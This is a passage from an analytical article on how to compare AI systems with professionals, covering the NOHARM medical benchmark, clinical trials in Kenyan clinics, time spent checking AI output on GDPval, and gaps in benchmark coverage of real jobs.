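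Both results can be true because one case can contain several errors. If the same model was worst on both measures, its 40 errors fell in about 22 cases, or almost two per case. The 29 errors from doing nothing fell in more than 22 cases, so few of those cases can have had more than one or two.

Doing nothing leaves out every necessary action, so its 29 severe omissions are the most any model could make. A model with 40 severe errors must therefore have made at least 11 by recommending something dangerous.

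The share of cases with a harmful error is more useful to a clinic that wants to know how many patients its AI might endanger. Doctors who check the AI's advice have more use for the number of harmful errors, because they may cross out one dangerous drug and miss another. A results table could include both figures with one extra column.

In the 2025 version, only the weaker AI systems made more than the 29 errors that result from doing nothing, and the best made far fewer. PPC Land incorrectly reported that every system exceeded 29.

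The two versions of NOHARM are not directly comparable either. Doing nothing is the same strategy in both versions, but its rate rose from at most 29% of cases (29 errors can't affect more than 29 cases) to 37%, so the cases, the ratings or the scoring must have changed. This may also explain some of the change in the AI systems' rates, the lowest of which fell from about 9% to 2.9%.

### Did the best model beat ten internists?

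For the expert baseline in the 2025 version, ten specialists in internal medicine gave advice on 30 of the cases. On safety, the best AI model scored 9.7 points higher than the specialists, and the weakest models scored 19.2 points lower. A hospital that reads only about the best model could therefore buy a different one that is much less safe than its own doctors.

The safety score gives a mild error a weight of 1, a moderate error 5 and a severe error 25, up to a limit for each case, so it is not a harm rate. A lead of 9.7 points could come from a few severe errors that the physicians made and the AI avoided, or from a larger number of moderate ones. The score alone doesn't show how many fewer patients the best model would put at risk.

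The physicians did about as well as the models on restraint, which measures how well an adviser avoids unnecessary actions, but they were less complete than the average model. This suggests that their main weakness was leaving things out rather than recommending things they shouldn't have.

The size of the gaps is uncertain because Wu and colleagues used the models' results to pick the 30 cases. If they favoured cases on which models differed widely, the best model would look better than it is and the weakest would look worse, while the physicians' results would not change. Picking 30 cases at random would have avoided this problem without adding work.

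The best model was the top scorer among 33 models, so luck probably exaggerates its lead. The team applied a statistical correction that limits false positives but doesn't shrink an exaggerated lead.

Internists are a sensible baseline for what a patient might receive while waiting for a specialist, but a poor one for the specialist's reply, since a general internist may rarely treat an unusual rash. Specialists helped write the answer key but did not take the test themselves.

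Wu and colleagues dropped this comparison from the 2026 version. They added a randomised study of 101 generalist physicians but report only the physicians' overall scores, which combine correctness and completeness. The newest harm rates therefore have no professional rate for comparison. The team has already graded those physicians' plans against the same menus, so it could calculate the physicians' harm rate without recruiting anyone else.

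### Could the menu favour AI?

Wu and colleagues created the menu of options for each case by asking eight language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, for good and bad recommendations. They collected 17,278 recommendations in total. A physician then used two models to help merge the duplicates, and physicians checked that every remaining option was plausible before the specialists rated it.

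An action that none of the eight models suggested was unlikely to be on the menu. If every model omits an unusual blood test that a patient needs, for example, the models aren't penalized, and a physician who orders the test gets no credit. Omissions shared by all the models would therefore lower their measured harm rates without making them safer.

The menu could also make physicians look better than they are, because a strange mistake that no model would suggest might go uncounted. But most severe errors are omissions, and the menu is probably more complete for actions that models suggest than for actions they omit. To correct this, several physicians could write their own plans for each case, and the team could add the actions in those plans to the menu before anyone rates it.

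The matching step may also penalize people who write briefly. Wu and colleagues describe it as very strict because it often treats an action as omitted if the advice implies it but doesn't state it. A doctor who tells a colleague to "treat as a simple infection" may assume that the patient should come back if the fever persists. Many of the omissions concerned counselling and follow-up of this kind. The strictness comes more from the rules than from the grading model, which agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other.

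For the same reasons, NOHARM's percentages don't predict how many patients would be harmed. They describe what could happen if a doctor followed the advice exactly and added nothing, but most doctors would add something.

### Three studies with different results

Besides the radiation oncology study, two others compared harm from AI and from doctors on the same cases. *Quality Evaluation of Large Language Model–Assisted Generation* (Zhu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) used hospital records of patients with acute poisoning in China. *Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used short cases written by Kenyan nurses. In all three studies, the graders weren't told who had written what.

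| Study | Measure | AI | Doctors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dennstädt and colleagues | Answers judged potentially harmful | 16% (8 of 50) | 13% (19 of 150) |
| Zhu and colleagues | Records that could cause permanent harm or worse | DeepSeek 3.1% (8 of 256), GPT-5.1 2.0% (5 of 256) | 0.8% (2 of 256) |
| Mwaniki and colleagues | Average score for extent of possible harm (1 to 5, higher is safer) | 4.29 to 4.68 | 3.16 |

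#### Radiation oncology

Physicians at ten European hospital departments supplied the questions. Three specialists with at least ten years' experience answered 50 of them, and so did OpenBioLLM-70B, an open medical model that a hospital can run on its own computers. The specialists could look things up but couldn't use generative AI. The physician who asked each question then judged its four answers.

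The study's 200 answers are too few to support Dennstädt and colleagues' conclusion that the model and the specialists were similar in potential harm. If we treat the answers as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −8 to +15 percentage points, so the model could be twice as likely as the specialists to give a harmful answer.

The specialists' individual results are more informative than their 13% average. The three gave 4, 7 and 8 harmful answers out of 50. The AI gave 8 (16%), as many as the least safe specialist and twice as many as the safest. A department that would otherwise ask the safest specialist would therefore increase its risk by more than the difference between 13% and 16% if it used the model instead.

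The blinding mostly failed. Reviewers correctly identified the source of 78% of the specialists' answers and 72% of the AI's, probably because the AI's were about twice as long. Reviewers who distrusted AI might therefore have been quicker to call its answers harmful. The specialists' answers had a median length of 17 words, so some may have seemed dangerous because they left out a warning that the specialist would have given in conversation.

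#### Poisoning records

Zhu and colleagues gave DeepSeek and GPT-5.1 the first two notes on each patient and had them write the next one, in which a senior physician normally reviews the diagnosis and treatment. They compared the models' notes with the ones senior physicians had actually written. Three experienced emergency physicians graded all the notes and rated the potential harm of any errors from 0 to 7.

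Zhu and colleagues report that high-harm records, those rated 4 or more, were significantly more common for the AI models, with a chi-square value of 7.8 and a P value of .02. The published counts don't support this. There were 15 high-harm records, so we would expect about five from each of the three writers if they were equally risky. The actual counts were 8, 5 and 2. The chi-square test squares each difference from the expected count and divides by that count, which gives (9 + 0 + 9)/5, or 3.6. The 753 other records add about 0.07, for a total of about 3.7. This corresponds to a P value of about 0.16, so a difference this large would be fairly common by chance.

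A paired test could give a smaller P value if the same patients had high-harm records from several writers, but the counts don't show whether they did, and the study describes an ordinary test. The difference may still be real. A study would need about 540 patients, roughly twice as many as this one had, for an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 0.8% to 3.1%.

The physicians' records had an average harm score of 0.45, compared with 0.71 for GPT-5.1's and 0.82 for DeepSeek's. Zhu and colleagues report that these averages didn't differ significantly, with an F value (which compares the variation between groups with the variation within them) of 0.97. But their published averages and standard deviations imply an F value of about 12.6, which would be highly significant, so at least one of the figures must be wrong. If the averages are right, the physicians' records were less harmful overall,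 even though there were too few high-harm records to be conclusive.

DeepSeek nevertheless received the highest quality score, 24.14 out of 25, compared with 23.86 for the physicians. It listed possible diagnoses more thoroughly and wrote better assessments of the patient's outlook. A hospital that looked only at the quality scores would choose DeepSeek, even though it had more high-harm records and made 2.56 errors per record, compared with 1.38 for the physicians.

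The physicians also made different kinds of mistakes from the AI models. They copied "pleural effusion" (fluid around the lungs) as "pericardial effusion" (fluid around the heart) and wrote doses in grams instead of milligrams. In one record they listed blood-pressure drugs that the patient had never received. The AI models more often left out changes in vital signs or important findings from an abdominal examination, and GPT-5.1 ordered too low a level of nursing care for a critically ill patient. A pharmacist might catch a dose a thousand times too high, but would have no reason to notice a missing abdominal finding.

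The physicians had an advantage because they could examine the patients, while the models had only notes written by the physicians' colleagues. But the physicians wrote their records during ordinary work and didn't know anyone would grade them.

#### Kenyan clinics

Mwaniki and colleagues tested five AI models on 507 cases from primary and emergency care. In a workshop, 51 clinicians wrote their answers by hand, as if advising a nurse, and usually took 10 to 15 minutes per case. Six Kenyan family physicians, working in pairs, graded the answers on 11 qualities.

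The models did better than the clinicians on both measures of harm. The table shows the scores for the extent of possible harm. Graders also scored how unlikely harm was, giving the clinicians an average of 3.68 and the models 4.54 to 4.81. One of the widest gaps was for leaving out critical information, where the clinicians scored 2.58 and the models 4.16 to 4.68. These scores are averages on a five-point scale, so they don't show what share of the answers was dangerous.

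More than half of the clinicians had less than a year's experience. That is a fair baseline for many Kenyan clinics, where doctors at this stage often supervise the nurses, but it would be misleading for a clinic with an experienced family physician. The graders had 10 to 16 years' experience. If a few clinicians with similar experience had answered some of the cases, their answers could have shown how much of the gap comes from inexperience.

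Other choices affected the gap in both directions. The organisers removed 231 poor or incomplete clinician answers from the full collection before the comparison, which made the clinicians look safer. But they told the models to act as a professor of primary healthcare and to use local guidelines, which probably encouraged fuller answers than a junior doctor would write by hand. The models did better by about 0.9 to 1.5 points on the two measures of harm, so their written advice was probably safer than these clinicians', but the study can't show whether patients would have fared better.

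### Why not use the profession's general error rate?

Testing professionals is expensive, but comparing an AI with doctors' rate of serious mistakes on a different task can be badly misleading. In the studies above, doctors had a harm rate of 13% in radiation oncology and 0.8% in the poisoning records. If Zhu and colleagues had compared DeepSeek's 3.1% with the 13%, it would have looked four times as safe as a doctor, although it had more high-harm records than the physicians on the same task. Dennstädt and colleagues' oncology model would have looked 20 times as dangerous as a doctor if they had used the 0.8%, although it was only slightly behind the specialists on the same task.

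Differences in difficulty can produce such errors even within one specialty. Suppose a family doctor makes a serious mistake in 1% of routine visits and 20% of puzzling ones, and one visit in 20 is puzzling. The doctor's overall rate is about 2%. An AI that makes serious mistakes in 10% of puzzling cases has half the doctor's error rate on those cases, but a developer who compared that 10% with the doctor's overall rate would conclude that the AI was five times as dangerous.

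General error rates also tend to measure different events. A review of hospital charts may count patients who were injured, whereas NOHARM counts advice that could injure someone. Many bad recommendations never reach the patient because a nurse questions them or the doctor has second thoughts. If nine in ten harmful recommendations were stopped this way and the rest caused injuries, a doctor who gave harmful advice in 10% of cases would have an injury rate of 1%. Comparing that injury rate with the rate of harmful advice from an AI that also erred in 10% of cases would make the AI look ten times worse than the doctor.

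Charts also omit some harm. If a doctor doesn't order a test that a patient needed, the chart contains no trace of the omission, and nobody may ever learn of it. Specialists who rate a fixed menu of options will notice it every time. Since most of the severe errors in NOHARM were omissions, a general rate based on charts could make doctors look much safer than they would in NOHARM.

A general rate can still help with planning. If a profession makes a serious mistake in about 1% of cases, a test with 50 cases will contain no such mistake about 60% of the time. Organisers would then know in advance that they need a much larger test to compare serious mistakes.

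## What should be compared when professionals work with AI?

Employers who adopt AI often want their professionals to use it, and separate scores for the professionals and the AI don't show how well they will work together. A doctor with an excellent AI model can still ignore its good advice or follow its bad advice. To find out, researchers need more arms, meaning conditions under which people or AI systems do the same tasks. A study may include up to four:

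- professionals alone, without reference materials
- professionals with their ordinary tools, such as search engines and textbooks
- professionals with AI as well as those tools
- AI alone.

The right pair of arms depends on the decision.

| Decision | Arms to compare |
|---|---|
| Should staff get the AI? | Professionals with AI, professionals with ordinary tools |
| Should the AI replace them? | AI alone, professionals with ordinary tools |
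| Should a professional stay involved once the AI is in use? | Professionals with AI, AI alone |
| How much do the ordinary tools help? | Professionals with ordinary tools, professionals alone |

Comparing professionals who have AI with professionals who have no reference materials or tools can credit AI with help that a textbook would have provided. In Microsoft's 2026 study, physicians with references scored 14 points higher than those without.

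An early trial shows how much a study's conclusion can depend on which arms it compares. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 50 physicians worked through cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with it and 74% with conventional resources only. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, according to the medical reference service Epocrates. A hospital that saw only the 92% and the 74% might expect GPT-4 to help its doctors far more than it helped those in the trial.

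Epocrates also cites a meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people worked with AI. The teams did better than the people alone when the people were better than the AI, but worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. This isn't a reason to keep AI from staff, because a team that does worse than its AI can still do better than its people would alone.

### Did AI help NOHARM's generalists?

The randomised study in NOHARM's newest version used a much stronger model. In April 2026, Wu and colleagues had 101 US generalist physicians write plans for NOHARM cases. Each physician did six cases:

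- two with search engines and medical references but no AI
- two with a chat window for GPT-5.4
- two with any resource, including GPT-5.4 and commercial medical AI tools.

Because every physician worked under all three conditions, a few unusually good ones couldn't give one condition an advantage. The order of the conditions also varied, so practice and tiredness affected them about equally. But a physician who has just read a thorough AI plan may write a more thorough plan for the next case without AI, which would make the benefit of AI look smaller than it is.

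Wu and colleagues scored the plans with a weighted F1 score, which combines precision (how much of the advice is appropriate) and recall (how many of the appropriate actions the plan includes). F1 is twice the product of precision and recall, divided by their sum. A plan with 80% precision and 50% recall scores about 62%, below the 65% average, because F1 gives more influence to the lower one. Severe errors count 24 times as much as mild ones.

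The physicians scored significantly higher in both conditions with AI. Wu and colleagues call the gains modest and show the averages in a chart, but do not state the differences in points. Even with AI, the physicians scored below many AI systems working alone on the same cases.

One reason is that many physicians didn't use the AI. GPT-5.4 was available for 404 of the 606 plans, but physicians messaged it for only 222, and 29 of the 101 physicians never messaged it at all. Some used other AI tools instead. Physicians who used AI outscored those who didn't by a wider margin than in the randomised comparison, but this is weaker evidence because those who chose to use it may already have been more careful.

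The physicians who did consult GPT-5.4 often left out appropriate actions that it had recommended. They sent an average of 1.8 messages per case, and sending more wasn't associated with a higher score. Adding all of its recommendations to their own plans would have raised their scores above GPT-5.4's. The physicians and the AI therefore made partly different mistakes, and a better way of working together could prevent more of them.

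The physicians may have had good reasons for some of the omissions, such as avoiding unnecessary tests, and NOHARM's strict grading may have exaggerated others. But the same grading applied to the AI systems, so it probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

A hospital that intends to have doctors check an AI's advice could also test a second AI as the checker. Wu and colleagues found that plans scored 2.6 percentage points higher on average when a model reviewed another model's work than when it reviewed its own. But adding a reviewer didn't always help, and the gains depended on a strong model doing the final review.

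The F1 score also doesn't show whether AI prevented severe harm. An earlier trial, *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, measured harm separately. It randomised 92 physicians to use conventional resources with or without GPT-4. According to *Better Together* (2025), an article from the Boston hospital Beth Israel Deaconess, 3.7% of answers written with GPT-4 had the potential for mild to moderate harm, compared with 5.3% of those written without it. The rates of potential severe harm were nearly identical.

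### Harmful advice in 16 Kenyan clinics

Both trials used written cases, as most such studies do. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* warns that such results don't establish safety or effectiveness in real care. Some of the best evidence from real care comes from Penda Health, which runs clinics in and around Nairobi. Most of its patients see clinical officers, who can diagnose and prescribe independently but are not doctors.

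In 2024, Penda's clinicians could click a button to send their notes on a patient to GPT-4o for advice before finishing the record. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues had Kenyan physicians review 1,469 of these records from 16 clinics.

| What the reviewers found | Records | Share of all records |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmful AI advice** | **115** | **7.8%** |
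| Clinician followed it fully | 25 | 1.7% |
| Clinician followed it partly | 42 | 2.9% |
| Clinician didn't follow it | 48 | 3.3% |
| **AI reduced a risk in the clinician's own notes** | **118** | **8.0%** |
| Removed it fully | 67 | 4.6% |
| Removed it partly | 51 | 3.5% |

According to the paper's abstract, the AI fully removed the risk in all 118 records, but in the detailed results it did so in only 67. The number of cases in which harmful advice reached the final record was also 67, by coincidence.

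The 7.8% includes harmful advice that clinicians ignored, and the 8.0% leaves out any new risks, so neither figure is the net effect of the AI. Subtracting the 67 records with harmful advice from the 118 with reduced risk wouldn't give the net effect either, because it would treat a slightly wrong allergy dose and a missed emergency as equal.

The subtraction is also valid only if every change was due to the AI. In many cases with major safety concerns, GPT-4o had endorsed a wrong test or treatment that was already in the clinician's notes. The clinician would probably have gone ahead with it anyway, so the AI failed to prevent the mistake but didn't cause it. Clinicians might also have corrected some of their mistakes without AI, for instance when a laboratory result arrived.

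Without a control group, nobody can tell how often either happened. Comparing these records with the clinics' other visits wouldn't solve the problem, because clinicians used the AI in 47% of consultations and may have chosen the harder ones.

Agweyu and colleagues also calculate that clinicians acted on 58% of the harmful advice but only 22% of the beneficial advice. This is probably partly because some of the harmful advice agreed with what they had already decided, while beneficial advice usually required them to change their plan.

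### What did the later trial find?

A trial in the same clinics had the control group that the review lacked. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomised 103 clinical officers to use Penda's electronic records with or without AI Consult, a newer version of the tool. This version checked the notes automatically, so officers no longer had to ask for advice. The trial enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025.

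The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days, as judged by experts. This captures the net effect much better than the review could, because it counts both the failures that bad advice causes and those that good advice does not prevent.

Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. But after adjustment for the clinic and the clinical officer, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment matters because the share of patients in the AI group differed between clinics. At one clinic, 1,088 patients saw an officer with AI and 401 saw one without, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. If treatment was more likely to fail at the first clinic even without AI, the unadjusted rates would make AI look worse than it was.

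The estimate is five fewer failures per 1,000 patients, with a range from 13 fewer to one more. A large benefit or a large increase in failures is therefore unlikely, but the trial can't show whether there was a small benefit.

The officers' written records improved more clearly. Experts reviewed 2,000 of them, and the odds that they judged the treatment plan appropriate were 71% higher with AI. An earlier study in the same network, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (2025), also found better records. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here. The evidence says proceed carefully* reports that AI Consult reduced diagnostic errors by 16% and treatment errors by 13% in that study of nearly 40,000 visits.

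Better records may have led to little measurable improvement in patients' health because about 98% of patients avoided treatment failure even without AI. Some of the improvement in the records may also reflect better writing rather than better care. The groups did not differ detectably in how often officers used antibiotics correctly for patients with a fever.

As in NOHARM, clinicians often didn't make full use of good advice. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI's most serious warnings and judged 4.2% of them unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. Officers fully followed 19.5% of the warnings, partly followed 57.3% and rejected the rest. The experts considered the officers' response unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

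The trial was too small to show whether AI changes the rate of rare, serious harm. Seventeen patients in the control group and 14 in the AI group died or went to hospital. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that detecting a modest difference in such events would take more than 100,000 patients. They also set no non-inferiority margin for safety, so the trial doesn't show that care with AI was as safe as care without it.

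### How much time does checking take?

Even when AI improves the work, checking its output can use up much of the time it saves. Patwardhan and colleagues estimated this for GDPval. They assumed that a professional gives the task to the AI, reviews the result and, if it isn't good enough, does the whole task without AI. The speed-up is:

H / (M + R + (1 − w)H)

- H is the time the professional needs without AI, an average of 404 minutes.
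- M is the time the AI needs, about 4.5 minutes for GPT-5.
- R is the time needed to review the AI's work, an average of 109 minutes.
- w is the share of the AI's work that is good enough, 0.39 for GPT-5.

GPT-5 takes an average of 4.5 minutes per task and the professional takes 404, so GPT-5 is 90 times as fast if nobody checks its work. With checking, the professional spends 109 minutes reviewing each output and redoes 61% of the tasks, which adds an average of 246 minutes per task. The total is about 360 minutes, which is only 1.12 times as fast as the professional working alone. Checking also reduces the cost advantage from 474-fold to 1.18-fold.

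A better model would save more time, but only up to a point:

| Share of AI work good enough (w) | Average time per task | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| 0.28 | 404 minutes | 1.0 |
| 0.39 | 360 minutes | 1.12 |
| 0.80 | 194 minutes | 2.1 |
| 1.00 | 114 minutes | 3.6 |

If the win rate is below about 28%, using the AI takes longer than not using it. The older GPT-4o, for example, had a win rate of 12.5% and a speed-up of 0.87. At a win rate of 80%, review takes up more than half of the remaining time. A model that finished instantly would barely change the speed-up, but halving the review time would raise it to 2.9. Even if the AI's work were always good enough, a professional who spent 109 minutes checking it would work less than four times as fast as without the AI.

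#### What counts as good enough?

Patwardhan and colleagues count the AI's work as good enough only if graders preferred it to the professional's. (They define w as wins alone, but their value of 0.39 is close to GPT-5's published win-or-tie rate, so it may include ties.) Most managers would accept a lower standard. Experts rated only about 29% of GPT-5's losing deliverables bad or catastrophic, which is roughly 18% of all its work. A manager who used the rest would have a w of about 0.8 and a speed-up of about 2.1, but would often be using work worse than the professional's.

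The estimate for review time is also rough. It comes from graders seeing a task for the first time. A manager who knows the client might be faster, but one who has to sign the accounts might check them more carefully. The formula also assumes that the review catches every unusable piece of work, so it could show a time saving from a shorter review that lets expensive mistakes through.

Other assumptions make AI look slower than it would be. A professional can often repair a weak AI draft instead of starting again, and someone may have to review the professional's work too. If every human deliverable also needed a 109-minute review, GPT-5's speed-up would rise from 1.12 to 1.20.

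Asking the AI to try again can help as well. With unlimited attempts, each followed by a review, the speed-up for GPT-5 would be 1.39. For GPT-4o it would fall to 0.46, because the professional would keep reviewing bad work.

These are calculations, since no professional in the study did the tasks with AI. A trial can measure the time directly. Physicians in the 92-person trial spent nearly two minutes longer per case with GPT-4, according to BIDMC. In the Kenyan trial, the median consultation lasted 11 minutes with or without AI.

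### How to design the trial

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 recommendations for studies that randomise people to work with or without AI. Its developers haven't yet tested whether following the recommendations improves research, but the two newest medical trials show why several of them matter.

One recommendation is to randomise in a way that limits how much the groups influence each other. Agweyu and colleagues randomised clinical officers instead of patients, because an officer who has learned something from the AI can't forget it for the next patient. Officers with and without AI still worked in the same clinics and could discuss cases. Randomising whole clinics would reduce this problem, but with only 16 clinics, chance differences between them could distort the result.

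Researchers should also check who uses the AI. In the Kenyan trial, a configuration error briefly gave AI Consult to some officers in the control group. In the NOHARM study, many physicians who had AI ignored it. In their main analysis, both teams compared the groups as assigned. This gives a fair estimate of what happens when an employer provides AI, though it may understate what AI could do for people who use it fully.

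Researchers should keep the AI the same throughout the trial, or at least record every change. If a company replaces the model halfway through, the result is an average across two models, one of which may no longer be available.

For new claims about the effects of AI, the guidelines recommend a P value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. The improvement in the Kenyan records easily meets this standard. Officers with AI also classified 50% of patients as at risk of diabetes, compared with 54% without it, but this difference has a P value of 0.023 and doesn't meet the standard. Agweyu and colleagues tested many secondary outcomes without correcting for the number of tests, so a difference of this size could easily be due to chance.

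An AI-alone arm is easy to add when a study uses written cases, as NOHARM does, because the AI can do the same cases as the physicians. It is much harder to add in a clinic. Researchers could give the AI the notes from each visit, but a clinical officer has already questioned and examined the patient to write them. An AI replacing the officer would have to collect that information itself, so a test based on the officer's notes would probably overestimate how well the AI would do alone.

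The guidelines also suggest stating each result in one sentence that names the people, the AI, the outcome, the comparison and the period. For the Kenyan trial, that sentence could read, "At 16 private clinics in and around Nairobi, giving clinical officers a record system with AI Consult led to an estimated five fewer treatment failures per 1,000 patients within 14 days (from 13 fewer to one more) than giving them the same system without AI." A rural public clinic with fewer laboratory tests and less staff training would need to be studied separately.

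## What else must be shown before AI is fit for professional work?

In Mercor's study, Claude Opus 5 outscored all 12 junior accountants on tasks that Barton describes as simplified and well defined. Suppose an accounting firm reads this and considers giving Claude everything its junior accountants do. To get from "matches experts on these tasks" to "fit for this job", the firm has to assume that:

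- Claude would do as well on new tasks of the same kind
- those tasks make up most of the job
- real clients would supply as much information as the test did
- Claude would do good work every time, not just on average
- it could handle the duties that the test left out
- its mistakes would do no more damage than the accountants' mistakes, even with every client depending on the same model.

Any of these assumptions could be false even if the study itself was flawless.

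### From tested tasks to the whole job

Scores can fall a long way on new tasks. GDPval's 220 public tasks have been available since 2025, and Mercor later extended the test with tasks it keeps private.

| Model | Public tasks | Mercor's extended set |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 78.6% | 65.3% |
| Opus 5 | 85.6% | 62.9% |
| Grok 4.6 | 86.0% | 61.8% |
| Opus 4.8 | 84.5% | 58.9% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 85.2% | 57.8% |

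Fable 5 scored lowest of the five models on the public tasks and highest on Mercor's set, so an employer who looked only at the public scores would have ranked it last. The other models may have learned more from the public tasks during training, or the new tasks may be harder. Professionals' scores on both sets would help distinguish between these explanations.

Tests also cover only a small part of most jobs. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* compares 29 AI benchmarks with O*NET, the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and the 18,797 tasks they involve. A language model matched each test question to these tasks, and Mercor counted a task as covered if at least five questions matched it. Only 208 of the occupations had any covered tasks.

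Those 208 occupations have an average of 4.4 covered tasks each, while a typical occupation has about 20 tasks on its list. O*NET lists 22 tasks for lawyers, for example, including drafting contracts and other documents, presenting evidence in court, and supervising legal assistants. If an AI drafts contracts as well as a lawyer, that is very little evidence that it can do the other two.

Mercor estimates that Americans spend 90% of their working hours on tasks that benchmarks cover barely or not at all. Coverage also varies by occupation. The benchmarks cover many of lawyers' tasks but hardly any of legal secretaries' tasks, and they cover 29 of 36 computing and mathematical occupations but only 12 of 89 in healthcare practice.

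The map understates how much testing exists. Mercor limited the number of benchmarks in each field and left out those that leading models have nearly solved. It also left out those that require only answers or advice, which probably excludes a lot of medical and legal testing. Mercor has a commercial interest in pointing out gaps, but *Toward Agent Benchmarks That Reflect Human Work*, by Zora Z. Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, presents a separate map that also shows narrow coverage. Mercor doesn't require benchmarks to have an expert baseline, so the number of tasks on which anyone has compared AI with professionals is probably even smaller.

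O*NET's lists are incomplete too. EconoTimes' *Worker Interviews Add 79 Tasks Missing From O*NET Database* (2026) reports that Stanford researchers asked workers in six occupations about their work and found 79 tasks that the lists omit, about 13 per occupation. A firm would therefore do better to ask its own staff how they spend their time. If they spend 40% of their time on month-end closes and the rest on chasing receipts, answering clients and correcting old records, an AI's perfect score on closes is evidence about only 40% of the job.

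### What if the request leaves something out?

Managers and clients often make vague requests, but GDPval's are unusually complete. Patwardhan and colleagues therefore wrote shorter versions, averaging 42% of the original length. They removed details such as where to find certain figures in the files, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. Expert graders rated GPT-5's work lower on the shorter requests, mainly because the model struggled to infer the missing context.

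GPT-5's original results therefore depended partly on information that a busy manager might not provide. But the experiment doesn't show that professionals cope better with short requests, because Patwardhan and colleagues collected new work only from GPT-5. GPT-5 also couldn't ask the manager questions, as most professionals would. A fairer test would give the short requests to both GPT-5 and professionals, and have someone who knows the client answer their questions. Short requests may also hurt newer models' results less than they hurt GPT-5's.

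*What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) identifies a shared weakness in GDPval, the Remote Labor Index and APEX-Agents, a Mercor test of banking, consulting and legal work. In all three, the AI gets one fixed request and hands in one set of results. APEX-Agents at least makes the AI search through irrelevant files and half-finished projects. But none of them includes a company's wider policies or strategy, which an employee would have to keep in mind.

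Brand and Burnham therefore expect that even an AI with very high scores would change these professions without replacing them. People would spend less time doing tasks and more time planning, delegating and checking, as programmers already do with coding agents. That seems right for an AI that has passed only these tests, though passing a later test with real clients and disorganized offices could justify a stronger conclusion.

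### Is the work good every time?

A client needs every set of accounts to be right, but most tests report an average score. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) measured the difference with 544 questions that people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right on repeated tries and on close variants of the same question.

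The same five models scored 100% when one success in several tries was enough. They could answer the questions, but not reliably.

Kelly and colleagues built the test from questions that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the 86% isn't an estimate of how reliable AI is at professional work. Also, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, while month-end closes are mostly text and numbers. Claude made no mistakes on the four closes in Mercor's study.

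Averages can hide inconsistency in longer work as well. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) found that agents' overall scores barely changed across three runs of the same test, with a correlation of at least 0.98 between runs, but only 79% of the individual results were the same in all three. The average is reliable enough for choosing between models, but not for predicting what a client will receive from a single run.

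Occasional mistakes also add up. If an AI gets each monthly close right 97% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it has only about a 69% chance of getting all 12 right in a year. A firm should therefore run each test task several times and report the share of tasks the AI got right every time. Accountants' performance varies too, so they need a similar test, using slightly different versions of each task.

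### Duties that tests leave out

A good professional notices when a request is incomplete, improper or beyond their competence. Most of the tests described so far give little or no credit for this. Microsoft's diagnosis test, for example, gave physicians no credit for referring a patient to a specialist.

An accounting test could include requests like these:

| Duty | The client's request | What earns the marks |
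|---|---|---|
| Asking for missing facts | "Should I buy the van before year end?", with no mention of when the year ends | Asking for the date before advising |
| Referring the case onward | Help with a tax return that turns out to involve a foreign trust | Sending the client to a specialist |
| Declining the work | Changing the date on an invoice to reduce this year's tax | Refusing and explaining why |

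The test would also need many ordinary requests, in which the client has supplied all the necessary information and wants something routine and lawful. Otherwise, an AI that always asked a question, referred the client or refused would get full marks. Accountants should take the test too, since some guess at missing dates or keep cases they should refer to someone else.

Surge AI's tax benchmark includes some of this, with incomplete instructions, conflicting records and problems the client hasn't raised, such as the deadline in the case of the woman selling her flat.

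A professional is also accountable for mistakes, and no benchmark can test that. If an accountant gives negligent advice, the client can sue or complain to the professional body, and the accountant's insurance may pay. An AI model can't lose a licence or pay damages. Before it takes over the work, the firm or the developer has to accept responsibility, and clients need to know which. The choice also affects safety, because whoever pays for the mistakes has a good reason to look for them.

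### One error, many clients

Relying on an AI for tax advice can be very different from relying on accountants, even when both have the same error rate. If 1,000 clients each face a 1% chance of receiving bad advice, ten will receive it on average in either case.

If many accountants make unrelated slips, the number of affected clients will usually be between 4 and 16 and will almost never exceed 20. At the other extreme, the AI might have a 1% chance of a fault that gives all 1,000 clients bad advice, and a 99% chance of giving bad advice to none. The average is ten in both cases, but an insurer or tax office that can deal with 16 cases may be unable to deal with 1,000.

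A real AI fault will usually fall between these extremes and affect clients who have something in common. Suppose the AI misreads a rule about vans, and 1% of clients have bought a van. With 1,000 clients, about ten get the wrong advice, the same number as with the accountants. With a million clients, about 10,000 do, possibly in the same month. A client who seeks a second opinion may get the same wrong answer from another firm that uses the same model, whereas a second accountant would probably catch the first one's mistake.

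This kind of fault is easy to miss in testing. A random sample of 100 clients would contain no van buyers more than a third of the time, and the AI would then appear to make no mistakes. Testers should deliberately include unusual types of client and report both the overall error rate and the number of clients the most widespread fault would affect.

Shared errors can, however, be easier to correct. Once somebody notices the van problem, the developer can fix the model and the firm can search for every client who bought a van. Unrelated slips by hundreds of accountants have to be found one at a time. Accountants can also share errors, for instance if they trained with the same outdated textbook, but they are less alike than copies of one model.

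### Waymo's crash rate and its freeway ban

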